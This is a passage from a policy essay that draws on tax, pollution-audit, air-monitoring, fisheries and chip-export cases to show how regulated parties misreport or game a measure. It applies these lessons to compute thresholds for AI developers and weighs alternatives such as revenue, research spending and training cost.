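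Kleven and his colleagues could randomise the audits and letters, but not who reported each person's income. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment, so third-party reporting might not make them as compliant as wage earners. The 40% figure is also probably too low, because even a thorough audit can miss cash that left no record.

Employers' wage reports are useful partly because employers deduct wages from their own taxable profit, so they pay more tax if they leave any out. A cloud company has a similar reason to record every chip-hour it can bill for. Either record can still be wrong if both sides gain from hiding the payment, as when a worker accepts a lower wage in cash.

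### Auditors whom the factory hires

Employers and cloud companies keep their records for their own purposes. When no such record exists, a government can require firms to hire an outside auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required this of plants with high pollution potential since 1996. The auditors measure each plant's emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state's pollution regulator.

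Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and it could lose the right to audit if it filed a false report. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

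Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 240 of 473 plants to keep hiring their own auditors as before. They randomly assigned auditors to the other 233 and paid those auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of these auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

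Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of airborne particle readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% of their own readings exceeded it.

The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit. This could have been innocent, because a plant that wanted to spend as little as possible on filters would aim for the same range. The colleges' measurements ruled out that explanation:

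| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors probably wrote down a figure just below the limit without measuring anything, even when a real measurement would have made the plant look better.

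Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new arrangement reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from using more honest firms.

Pollution itself fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings varied. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases where it found pollution less than 50% above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit. Better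 information therefore reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected a severe penalty.

The researchers tested all the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year in the plants with assigned auditors, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to clean up for the day. Two years may be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

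### Who should choose and pay an auditor

The Gujarat reform probably needed several changes at once, because each could fail on its own. With a higher fee but no repeat measurements, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. With repeat measurements alone, plants could still have chosen auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment alone would not have helped much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

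Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors from 2028, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could instead charge developers a fee, choose the auditors and pay them itself. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on reducing pollution, and that its benefits were worth about $7,300. An audit of an AI developer would cost far more, but still little compared with a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

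Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can examine a large AI developer's computing records, whereas between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat trial each year. An auditor that expects to meet the same developers repeatedly may go easy on them even if the state makes the assignment. In a small market, auditors also have more to lose from a reputation for bad work, but Duflo and colleagues cite recent American financial history as evidence that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as it would with an AI developer.

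Repeat checks would also be weaker for compute. The engineering colleges could take a new sample from the same chimney, but a second auditor of a training run would see the same records as the first. The second audit would expose an auditor who had done no work or ignored an obvious contradiction, but perhaps not a developer that had falsified the records beforehand.

### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

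Automatic instruments can take readings without an auditor. VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) reports that China's central government rewarded local governments for meeting its targets for reducing air pollution, but let them report their own results. The central government then introduced automatic monitoring, which the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) dates to 2014.

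Cities switched to the new system on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution reported shortly before and after each switch. Real air quality varies with the weather, but we would not expect it to worsen permanently on the day a city changes its monitors. Across 654 comparisons, the reported concentration of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

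A city that reported 100 units under the old system would now report 135. Assuming the new figure is correct, the city had been leaving out about 26% of its pollution. In a working-paper version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities and more polluted cities had under-reported more.

The jump includes every difference between the old system and the new one, which may include honest errors in the manual readings. The gaps were larger in more polluted cities, as one would expect if officials were under pressure to meet a target, though poorer cities may also have had worse equipment. Greenstone and colleagues describe the automation as a response to "suspected tampering", but the study does not prove that any particular official lied.

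The old figures also misled the public. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that residents had bought less protection than they would have with accurate information.

Some local officials then interfered with the automatic monitors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air inlets of monitoring equipment with cotton, and a court convicted them in 2017. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, people working for the head of the environmental bureau blocked inlets or sprayed water at six stations about a hundred times. A court convicted 16 people in 2018.

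Other cities have sent water-spraying trucks to the streets around their monitors. The monitors then correctly measure air that is cleaner than elsewhere in the city, so an inspector who tests them will find nothing wrong.

The 35% increase lasted despite these cases, which show that an automatic instrument changes how people have to cheat. An official who could once just write down a lower number now has to enter a station or send out a truck, perhaps repeatedly, and that leaves witnesses and physical evidence.

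### Ecuadorian firms that learned what the tax authority knew

Firms in Ecuador could escape the effect of independent measurement without altering the measurement itself. Firms there list their purchases from each supplier on their value-added tax returns, so the tax authority can calculate a firm's minimum sales by adding up what its customers report buying. The authority also uses credit card, customs and bank records, but cash sales to consumers generally leave no third-party report.

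The authority hardly used this information until 2011. Among about 88,500 firms, 24% of annual returns showed less revenue than the third-party reports. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms with such gaps and asked them to file corrected returns for earlier years. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how the firms responded. The sales had taken place long before, so the firms could change only what they reported.

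Most firms did nothing. Between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the round of notices. Some emails never arrived, and the authority could not legally prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice unless it had delivered one in person. Many firms probably guessed they were safe.

In the rounds where the notice stated the third-party figure, firms that raised their declared revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. But they also declared 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. Ecuador taxed profit, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

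Take an invented firm that declared $200,000 in revenue and $190,000 in costs. The authority's records show revenue of $300,000, a gap of $100,000. The firm follows the average pattern. It has to share 15% of its profit with employees and then pays 25% tax on the rest:

| | First return | If only revenue changes | With the added costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200,000 | $293,000 | $293,000 |
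| Costs | $190,000 | $190,000 | $279,280 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $103,000 | $13,720 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.0% | 35.2% | 4.7% |
| Tax | $2,125 | $21,888 | $2,916 |

The notice reveals $100,000 of missing revenue but brings in only $791 of extra tax, instead of the $19,763 the firm would owe if it had not changed its reported costs.

The profit rate helps explain the added costs. Tax officials in Ecuador told the researchers that they look closely at profit as a share of revenue when deciding whom to audit. A firm therefore has a reason to hide sales and costs together, so that it looks like a small business with a normal profit rate. In 26% of returns, firms had declared lower costs than supplier and customs records showed. Once the authority knows about the sales, the firm has to add costs or accept a much larger tax bill, but adding too many would lower its profit rate enough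 to attract an audit.

Some of the added costs may therefore have been genuine, since a firm that hid $93,000 of sales might well have hidden the related purchases too. But Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest corrections explain most of the pattern. Firms most often put the extra amount under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. The profit rate on the added business was also unrelated to the rate the firm had reported before, though the two should have been related if the firm had simply forgotten part of its trade. Only a full audit could show which costs were real, and the authority had hoped to avoid that expense by using third-party information.

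The study had no control group, so the researchers compared each firm's corrected return with its earlier one. This comparison is reasonable because firms that received no notice almost never changed their old returns. However, the results come only from the minority of firms that responded, and the authority had picked firms with large gaps.

Earlier notices mentioned a gap without stating its size. Firms that raised their declared revenue after receiving one added only 36 cents per dollar of the gap. When later notices gave the figure, more than a third of the firms that responded declared exactly that amount, even though the authority's figure was only a minimum. The comparison suggests that firms declared what they thought the authority already knew, but it is not a clean experiment because the authority also changed how it selected firms between rounds.

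### The item that could cancel a verified compute figure

Independent measurement reduced false reporting of the item it covered. In Ecuador, however, the government lost most of the gain because firms could adjust another item that nobody had verified. Danish wage earners had less opportunity to do this, since third parties reported most of their deductions as well as their wages. A factory in Gujarat could not subtract anything from a reading taken at its chimney. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of work with several tasks predicts the same shift toward whatever is not measured.

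Carrillo and colleagues write in a policy brief that third-party reports could become more useful as they cover more transactions and as tax authorities get better at checking the transactions they don't cover. For compute, the part left to check includes utilisation and the operations that the law lets a developer exclude, neither of which can be determined from a cloud company's bill.

Suppose a developer rents H100 chips for 10.5 million chip-hours and uses all of them for one training run at 40% utilisation. The true total is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer declares only 6.5 million hours, and the European Commission then obtains the cloud company's bill:

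| | First declaration | Honest correction | Correction with an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours declared | 6.5 million | 10.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Hours attributed to failed experiments | 0 | 0 | 4 million |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Training compute | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The developer has accepted the verified number of hours in full, but its total is still below the European threshold. Failed experiments, which the Commission leaves out of the total, could therefore be used in a compute report the way administrative costs were used in Ecuador. Every serious developer has failed experiments, and an outsider has little basis for judging how many are normal.

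The developer has less room to misreport utilisation. To bring the run below 10^25 FLOP through utilisation alone, it would have to claim less than 27%, which is unusually low for a large run. But it could also claim 35% and attribute about 2.5 million hours to failed experiments, and neither figure would look extreme.

The cloud company's records might limit the offset if they show which chips worked together and for how long. A developer would struggle to describe one job that occupied thousands of chips for weeks as a series of small experiments. It could still claim that it had abandoned a large run and started again, which does happen. The Commission would then need the logs and saved versions of the abandoned model, and checking those would be closer to a full audit than to comparing two numbers.

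The order of questions could matter too. If the Commission told the developer what one cloud company had billed, the developer could account for only those hours and leave out chips it had rented elsewhere. The Ecuadorian firms that matched the figure in their notices did much the same. The Commission would learn more by first asking for an account of all chips and their uses, including failed experiments, and then comparing it with the bill. A developer that gave an incomplete answer would then risk a fine if it had underestimated how much the Commission already knew.

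## What happened when regulators changed the measure

Besides having someone else do the measuring, a regulator can choose a different quantity to regulate. Fisheries managers did this when they began to limit the catch instead of relying on limits on boats and days at sea. The US government did it when it rewrote its limits on the AI chips that companies may sell to China.

### Why limits on fishing effort wore out

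A limit on vessels, engine power or days at sea holds down the catch only if a day's fishing takes about the same share of the stock every year. Fisheries biologists write this as

F = q × f

F is the rate at which fishing removes fish from a stock, f is effort, such as days at sea, and q is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. When managers limited effort, boat owners increased catchability. After Alaska restricted its salmon seiners to 58 feet long, owners built wider and deeper boats of exactly that length. Owners in other places bought sonar, satellite navigation and better nets, none of which counted as effort.

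In 2019, Palomares and Pauly used more than 50 earlier studies to estimate how much a fleet's fishing power grows each year. They put the average at 2%, according to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years, pressuring stocks*. UBC, the Canadian university behind the project, gives the example of ten boats that have the fishing power of twenty a generation later, and says most managers ignore the change. If a manager cuts a fleet's days at sea by 15%, a 2% yearly gain cancels the cut in about eight years. The average may be somewhat high, since researchers have more reason to study fleets that have just adopted new equipment.

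This adjustment was real and lawful, and it would have happened even if every engine certificate had been accurate. At 2% a year, fishing power takes 35 years to double, compared with perhaps nine months for the algorithmic progress that weakens compute thresholds.

### From effort to catch

A catch quota limits how much fish can be caught, and most of Europe uses it alongside limits on fishing effort. A total quota covers a whole stock, and many governments also divide it into individual quotas for each vessel or company. Without that division, owners race to catch fish before their rivals do. In the Alaskan halibut fishery, managers kept the fleet within its total quota by shortening the season. By the early 1990s, they were opening the main fishing grounds for only two or three days a year. The United States introduced individual quotas there in 1995, and the season grew to about eight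 months.

Better equipment no longer loosens the limit directly, because a boat with better sonar only fills its quota sooner. It can still loosen the limit indirectly, because scientists often estimate the size of a stock from how much boats catch per day. If the daily catch stays level for ten years while boats improve by 2% a year, the stock has shrunk by about 18%, and a quota based on the uncorrected figure will be too high.

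### Discarding, high-grading and false landings

Many quotas counted only the fish that a vessel brought ashore. Take an invented vessel with a quota of 10 tonnes, whose catch is half large fish worth €4,000 a tonne and half small fish worth €2,000. Its owner earns more by throwing back the small ones, a practice called high-grading:

| | Keeps everything | Keeps only large fish |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 10 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
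| Thrown back | 0 | 10 tonnes |
| Landed and counted | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Sales | €30,000 | €40,000 |

High-grading is profitable if catching the extra 10 tonnes costs less than €10,000. Many of the discarded fish die, so the vessel may kill up to twice as many fish as its record shows, even though the record is accurate under the rule.

Until 2015, EU law required a vessel that had used up its quota for a species to throw back any more that it caught. The EU then phased in a ban on discarding species under quota, completing it in 2019. A vessel that secretly discards fish and leaves them out of its logbook is now misreporting, but the catch an inspector sees on the quay looks the same as it did when discarding was legal.

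Discarding is hard to measure because few people see it. Kelleher's 2005 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that vessels threw back about 8% of the world's catch. That figure includes fisheries without quotas and fish that nobody wanted to buy, so it does not measure the effect of quotas.

Quotas also gave owners a reason to falsify landings. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fleets in New England, pleaded guilty in 2017 to a scheme that mislabelled about 355 tonnes of fish. Quota for cod and flatfish was scarce, so he reported them as haddock, for which he had plenty. American rules require the buyer to report each landing too, but Rafael owned the company that bought the fish. In Scotland, skippers landed undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million in the early 2000s with the help of processing factories, some of which had hidden scales.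 In both cases a second record existed, but it was useless as a check because the business that kept it took part in the fraud.

### What cameras did

Governments have tried putting cameras on deck to see what vessels throw back. In Danish trials that began in 2008, skippers received extra quota in return for carrying cameras and counting all the cod they caught, including any they discarded. Their vessels landed a larger share of small cod than comparable vessels without cameras, which suggests that the other vessels were discarding small cod to save quota for more valuable fish (high-grading). However, the skippers had volunteered, and those with the most to hide had little reason to join.

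Australia made cameras compulsory in several fisheries in 2015, so the data there aren't limited to crews who volunteered for them. In a 2019 study, Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from before and after the change, and found that crews in some of those fisheries reported more discards and more accidental catches of protected animals after it. As with the automatic monitors in Chinese cities, the increase suggests earlier under-reporting, though some of it may reflect real changes in the catch.

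The groundfish fishery in British Columbia keeps the cost of cameras down by treating the skipper's logbook as the official record and using the video to check it. Reviewers watch a random sample of about 10% of the hauls, and watch more at the skipper's expense if the two don't match. On a trip with 40 hauls, a skipper who falsified five of them would have about a 43% chance of having at least one in the sample. Skippers can't tell in advance which hauls the reviewers will watch, so they have a reason to record all of them accurately.

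The EU is following more slowly. The 2023 regulation that requires engine monitors also requires cameras on larger vessels with a high risk of illegal discarding, and both requirements apply from January 2028.

### Whether quotas left the fisheries better off

Costello, Gaines and Lynham published the best-known comparison in 2008. They used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for more than 11,000 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted individual quotas or similar shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its previous maximum. By 2003, fisheries with individual quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest.

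Countries such as New Zealand and Iceland, which adopted quotas early, also had capable fisheries agencies, and these may deserve part of the credit. Official catch figures are also unreliable where crews discard fish or land them secretly. Essington's 2010 study of North American fisheries, which also used estimates of the stocks themselves, was less encouraging. It found that individual quotas made catches and stocks steadier from year to year but did not clearly make the stocks larger.

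The evidence that individual quotas end the race to fish is stronger. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) paired 39 American fisheries that had adopted these quotas with similar fisheries that had not, and found that seasons became longer. Longer seasons are safer because crews no longer have to sail in a storm to catch any fish.

Catch quotas seem to have been an improvement on limits on days at sea, even though vessels found new ways to game them. A vessel that discards many low-value fish to save its quota for better ones may kill twice its quota, but the older limits didn't cap the catch.

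### The October 2022 chip limits

Chip controls moved through the same kind of cycle in a few years. The US Commerce Department's export agency decides which chips need a licence before a company may sell them to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed one if it reached two limits at once:

- a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
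- a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. The score accounts for bit length, so it hardly depends on the number format, which causes many problems in estimates of training compute. For example, Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824 in its 16-bit format and 15,832 in its 8-bit format. The agency included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

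Both limits were just low enough to catch Nvidia's A100. The table gives processing scores and densities calculated from the published or widely reported specifications of the chips' data-centre versions. For the A100 and A800, it gives the memory speed of the 80-gigabyte version. Density, which the 2022 rule did not use, is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Memory speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
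|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | About 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | About 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | No |

Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, about a month after the rule, and the H800 the following spring. Each was an existing chip with slower links and the same processing score. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software designed to use the slower links efficiently.

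Nvidia's chips were slower at exchanging data, as a customer could have confirmed, so Nvidia did not misreport anything. Selling a chip with links of 600 gigabytes per second and printing 400 in the manual would have been misreporting. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a seller could not avoid it by lowering the speed with a setting that the buyer could reverse, as an owner can with a derated engine.

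### Performance density and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed. The agency had learned that chips outside the original limits could train AI models almost as well as those inside them. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new rule to capture the A800 and H800. It took effect in November 2023 and divided data-centre chips into two groups:

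| Group | Processing score | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Sellers could export chips in the less powerful group to China without an ordinary licence if they notified the government in advance and it did not object within 25 days. This let officials see the chips just below the main limit. Nothing comparable exists for AI models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

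The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each quarter would score 3,956, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each piece would score about 1,582 and would not need a licence, though connecting so many small chips would be slower and more expensive.

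The rule also defined a chip's processing score more strictly, after companies complained that they could calculate it in several ways and the agency agreed. This left less room for favourable counting. But the rule also exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which introduced a new matter of judgement. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,285. At the end of December 2023 the company released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, which scored about 4,707.

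The H20 followed in 2024. Its processing score of 2,368 was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2, so it did not even require notification. Nvidia had again adjusted a chip lawfully, but this time it gave up much more performance. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed, while the H20 had only 15% of the H100's. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take about 47 million H20-hours, compared with 7 million H100-hours.

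The H20 made up for some of this with the H100's full link speed and faster memory than the H100, neither of which the rule counted. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate text, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each new token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user, and an H20 about 57. With many users at once, processing speed matters more and the H100 is faster. The controls therefore restricted training much more than use, just as reasoning models were increasing the demand for computation after training.

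### The rules after the H20

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would control the new chip the next day. But the government let Nvidia sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025. It then required one for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. A December 2024 rule had already begun to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips use. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets that rule as an attempt to close loopholes.

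The government then loosened the limits. It agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. In a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved from generally refusing licences for such chips to considering each application separately, if the chip's processing score was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, met both conditions. The rule added memory speed to the measure, but set the limit far above the H20's speed. The government had changed what it was willing to let Nvidia sell, so later Chinese access to better chips is not evidence that the 2023 measure failed.

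A new agency rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company access to a combined processing score of more than 12 million. The limit applies worldwide, and data centres that share computing resources or workloads are counted together. The rule also covers companies based in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such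 as those of online shops.

Twelve million is the combined score of about 750 H100s, which would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. A combined score removes the advantage of spreading the same performance over more chips, at least for chips that the controls already cover. A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. It could not easily split one training run across them, because sharing the work would link the data centres under the rule. But it could run separate experiments or serve customers from each.

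The new limit depends on who controls the customer, which is harder to check than a chip's speed. Data centres have to investigate their customers' owners, a duty that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) predicts will be significant. A customer that wants to stay below the limit has a reason to hide its owner.

### What the two changes had in common

There is no good evidence that the new measure reduced misreporting in either case. Fishers who understated their engine power could keep doing so under the remaining capacity limits, and once there were quotas, they could falsify their landings as well. There was little misreporting of chip performance to reduce. The 2022 rule used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and manufacturers want customers to see a high number. AI developers lack that restraint because they can give regulators and customers different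 figures.

The suspected deception over chips is about where they end up. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A better measure of performance might not have prevented such a diversion, because the chips may already have been above every limit.

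| | Fisheries | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Old measure | Vessels, engine power, days at sea | Processing and link speed together |
| Lawful adjustment to it | Better equipment, about 2% more fishing power a year | Slower links, within about a month |
| New measure | Catch, often counted as landings | Processing and density |
| Gaming of the new measure | Discards, high-grading, false landings | A slower chip with fast memory, within months |
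| Result | Probably better, though not for every stock | A much larger loss of performance for each redesigned chip |

The chip case suggests judging any replacement measure by how much useful performance the regulated party must give up to get under it. Nvidia could satisfy the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips, and its customers lost little useful performance. To satisfy the 2023 rule, it had to remove most of the processing speed, which was close to what the government wanted. A landings quota fails this test because a vessel that high-grades can stay within the quota and still kill more fish.

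Regulators took far longer to change the measure than Nvidia took to adjust to it. The agency replaced its first chip limit after a year, but it took about 18 months to restrict the H20. In October 2023 it wrote that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and it asked cloud companies for advice on know-your-customer rules, but the rule on remote access came three years later. The agency also saw a risk in advance notice, and defended the quick start of its 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

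## Alternatives to compute figures declared by developers

Legislators could base the extra duties on something other than the compute a developer declares. AI laws and bills already use revenue and development cost, and others have proposed research spending, capability tests, user numbers and compute meters. The merits of each depend on who produces the number, what a developer can still choose or hide, what new ways of gaming the rules it would create, and how well the number tracks risk.

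### Annual revenue

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 reserve their heavier duties for developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's amended act follows the same pattern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that most of California's obligations depend on this condition, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's annual audit does too.

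A company's accountants produce the revenue figure, and outside auditors usually check it. Large AI developers also have less reason to hide sales than the small Spanish firms did.

The developer still has some choice over how it counts revenue. Suppose a cloud company resells a developer's model for $100 million and keeps $20 million. Depending on the contract, the developer books either the full $100 million or the $80 million it receives. If it has $410 million of other sales, its total revenue is either $510 million or $490 million. The laws refer to gross revenue, which favours the higher figure, but a developer could rewrite the contract so that the cloud company is the seller.

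Splitting the business into several companies would not keep a developer under the revenue threshold, because the revenue of affiliates counts too. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A small AI subsidiary of a large retailer therefore counts as a large developer if it trains a frontier model. But an investor that pays for most of a developer's chips without controlling the company is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count.

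The bigger weakness of a revenue test is that it can miss frontier developers that have not gamed it. SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, whether or not the model is released, but the heavier duties also depend on revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product to sell. A company like that could train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties. A developer whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 could also owe only the lighter duties until January 2029, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

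Revenue is a poor measure of risk because it depends on prices and customers rather than on what a model can do. A developer that gives away a dangerous model may earn nothing from it. Revenue is more useful for judging which companies can afford an audit.

### Research spending by the whole company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

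Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that the companies at the frontier, and their budgets, change more slowly than the models do. Using a company's budget also avoids some awkward questions about training compute. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved version, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computation for running it count as training? If a covered model designs a more efficient architecture, should the next model inherit its status? They think these questions have answers, but ones that would soon go out of date and differ between states.

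They also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or run dozens of small models together as one capable system. OpenAI's o1-mini, which probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train, outperformed many larger models at programming. A threshold based on the company's spending would cover all these cases.

The company's accountants would produce the spending figure, but few of them already have it. Alphabet reported about $49 billion of research and development for 2024 without separating out its work on general-purpose models. Alphabet is surely far above the $1 billion threshold, so the missing breakdown would matter only for companies closer to it. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broadly capable AI, and such a company could lower its figure by describing the engineers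 doing that work as improving a search product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat businesses under common control as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This seems right for subsidiaries but not for discounts. Suppose a developer spends $1.1 billion, including $300 million on chips rented from a cloud company that has invested in it. If the cloud company halves its price in return for more shares, the developer's recorded spending falls to $950 million with no change to its research. A rule could prevent this by valuing such deals at market prices, but someone would have to estimate those prices.

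Regulators could partly check declared compute against tax filings. Companies claim tax credits for research, so they have a reason to report a high figure to the tax authority and a low one to the AI regulator. The two figures would be defined differently, but a large gap between them would be worth investigating.

Spending is a better measure of the risk from how a company behaves than of the risk from what any one model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it would miss models with dangerous capabilities from developers that spend less, if those capabilities spread, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They argue that the companies at the frontier would still need their own rules.

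Later proposals have responded by using the spending test alongside compute. Ball still expects compute thresholds to age poorly, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, but he supports SB 53, which uses one.

### The cost of developing a model

The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition to keep the bill from covering ordinary models as computing became cheaper. New York's original RAISE bill used the same two figures. Both bills counted only compute costs toward the $100 million.

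Where a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoice shows the cost. A developer that owns its chips has to work out a price. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. Suppose each chip costs $40,000 with its share of servers and networking, and uses 11 cents of electricity an hour:

| How the developer prices an hour | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
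| Chip written off over five years | $1.02 | $71 million |
| Chip written off over three years | $1.63 | $114 million |
| Market rental price | $2.00 | $140 million |

The same training run can cost more or less than $100 million depending on how long accountants expect a chip to last. SB 1047 dealt with this by using the average market price of cloud compute when training began. But the developer was to assess that price itself, and rental prices vary with the length of the contract. At $1.40 per chip-hour, for example, a run of 70 million chip-hours costs $98 million, which is just under $100 million.

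DeepSeek arrived at its figure of under $6 million for V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost more than $8 million.

Erben and colleagues call a cost threshold feasible but see little to gain from it. It measures the same operations as a compute threshold, and nobody has settled whether the cost should include salaries and experiments. A dollar also buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year as it did the year before. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations today and would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 in three years. The compute needed to reach a fixed cost threshold would therefore rise steadily, which would exempt models that have become ordinary but also capable models that have become cheap to train.

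### Capability tests

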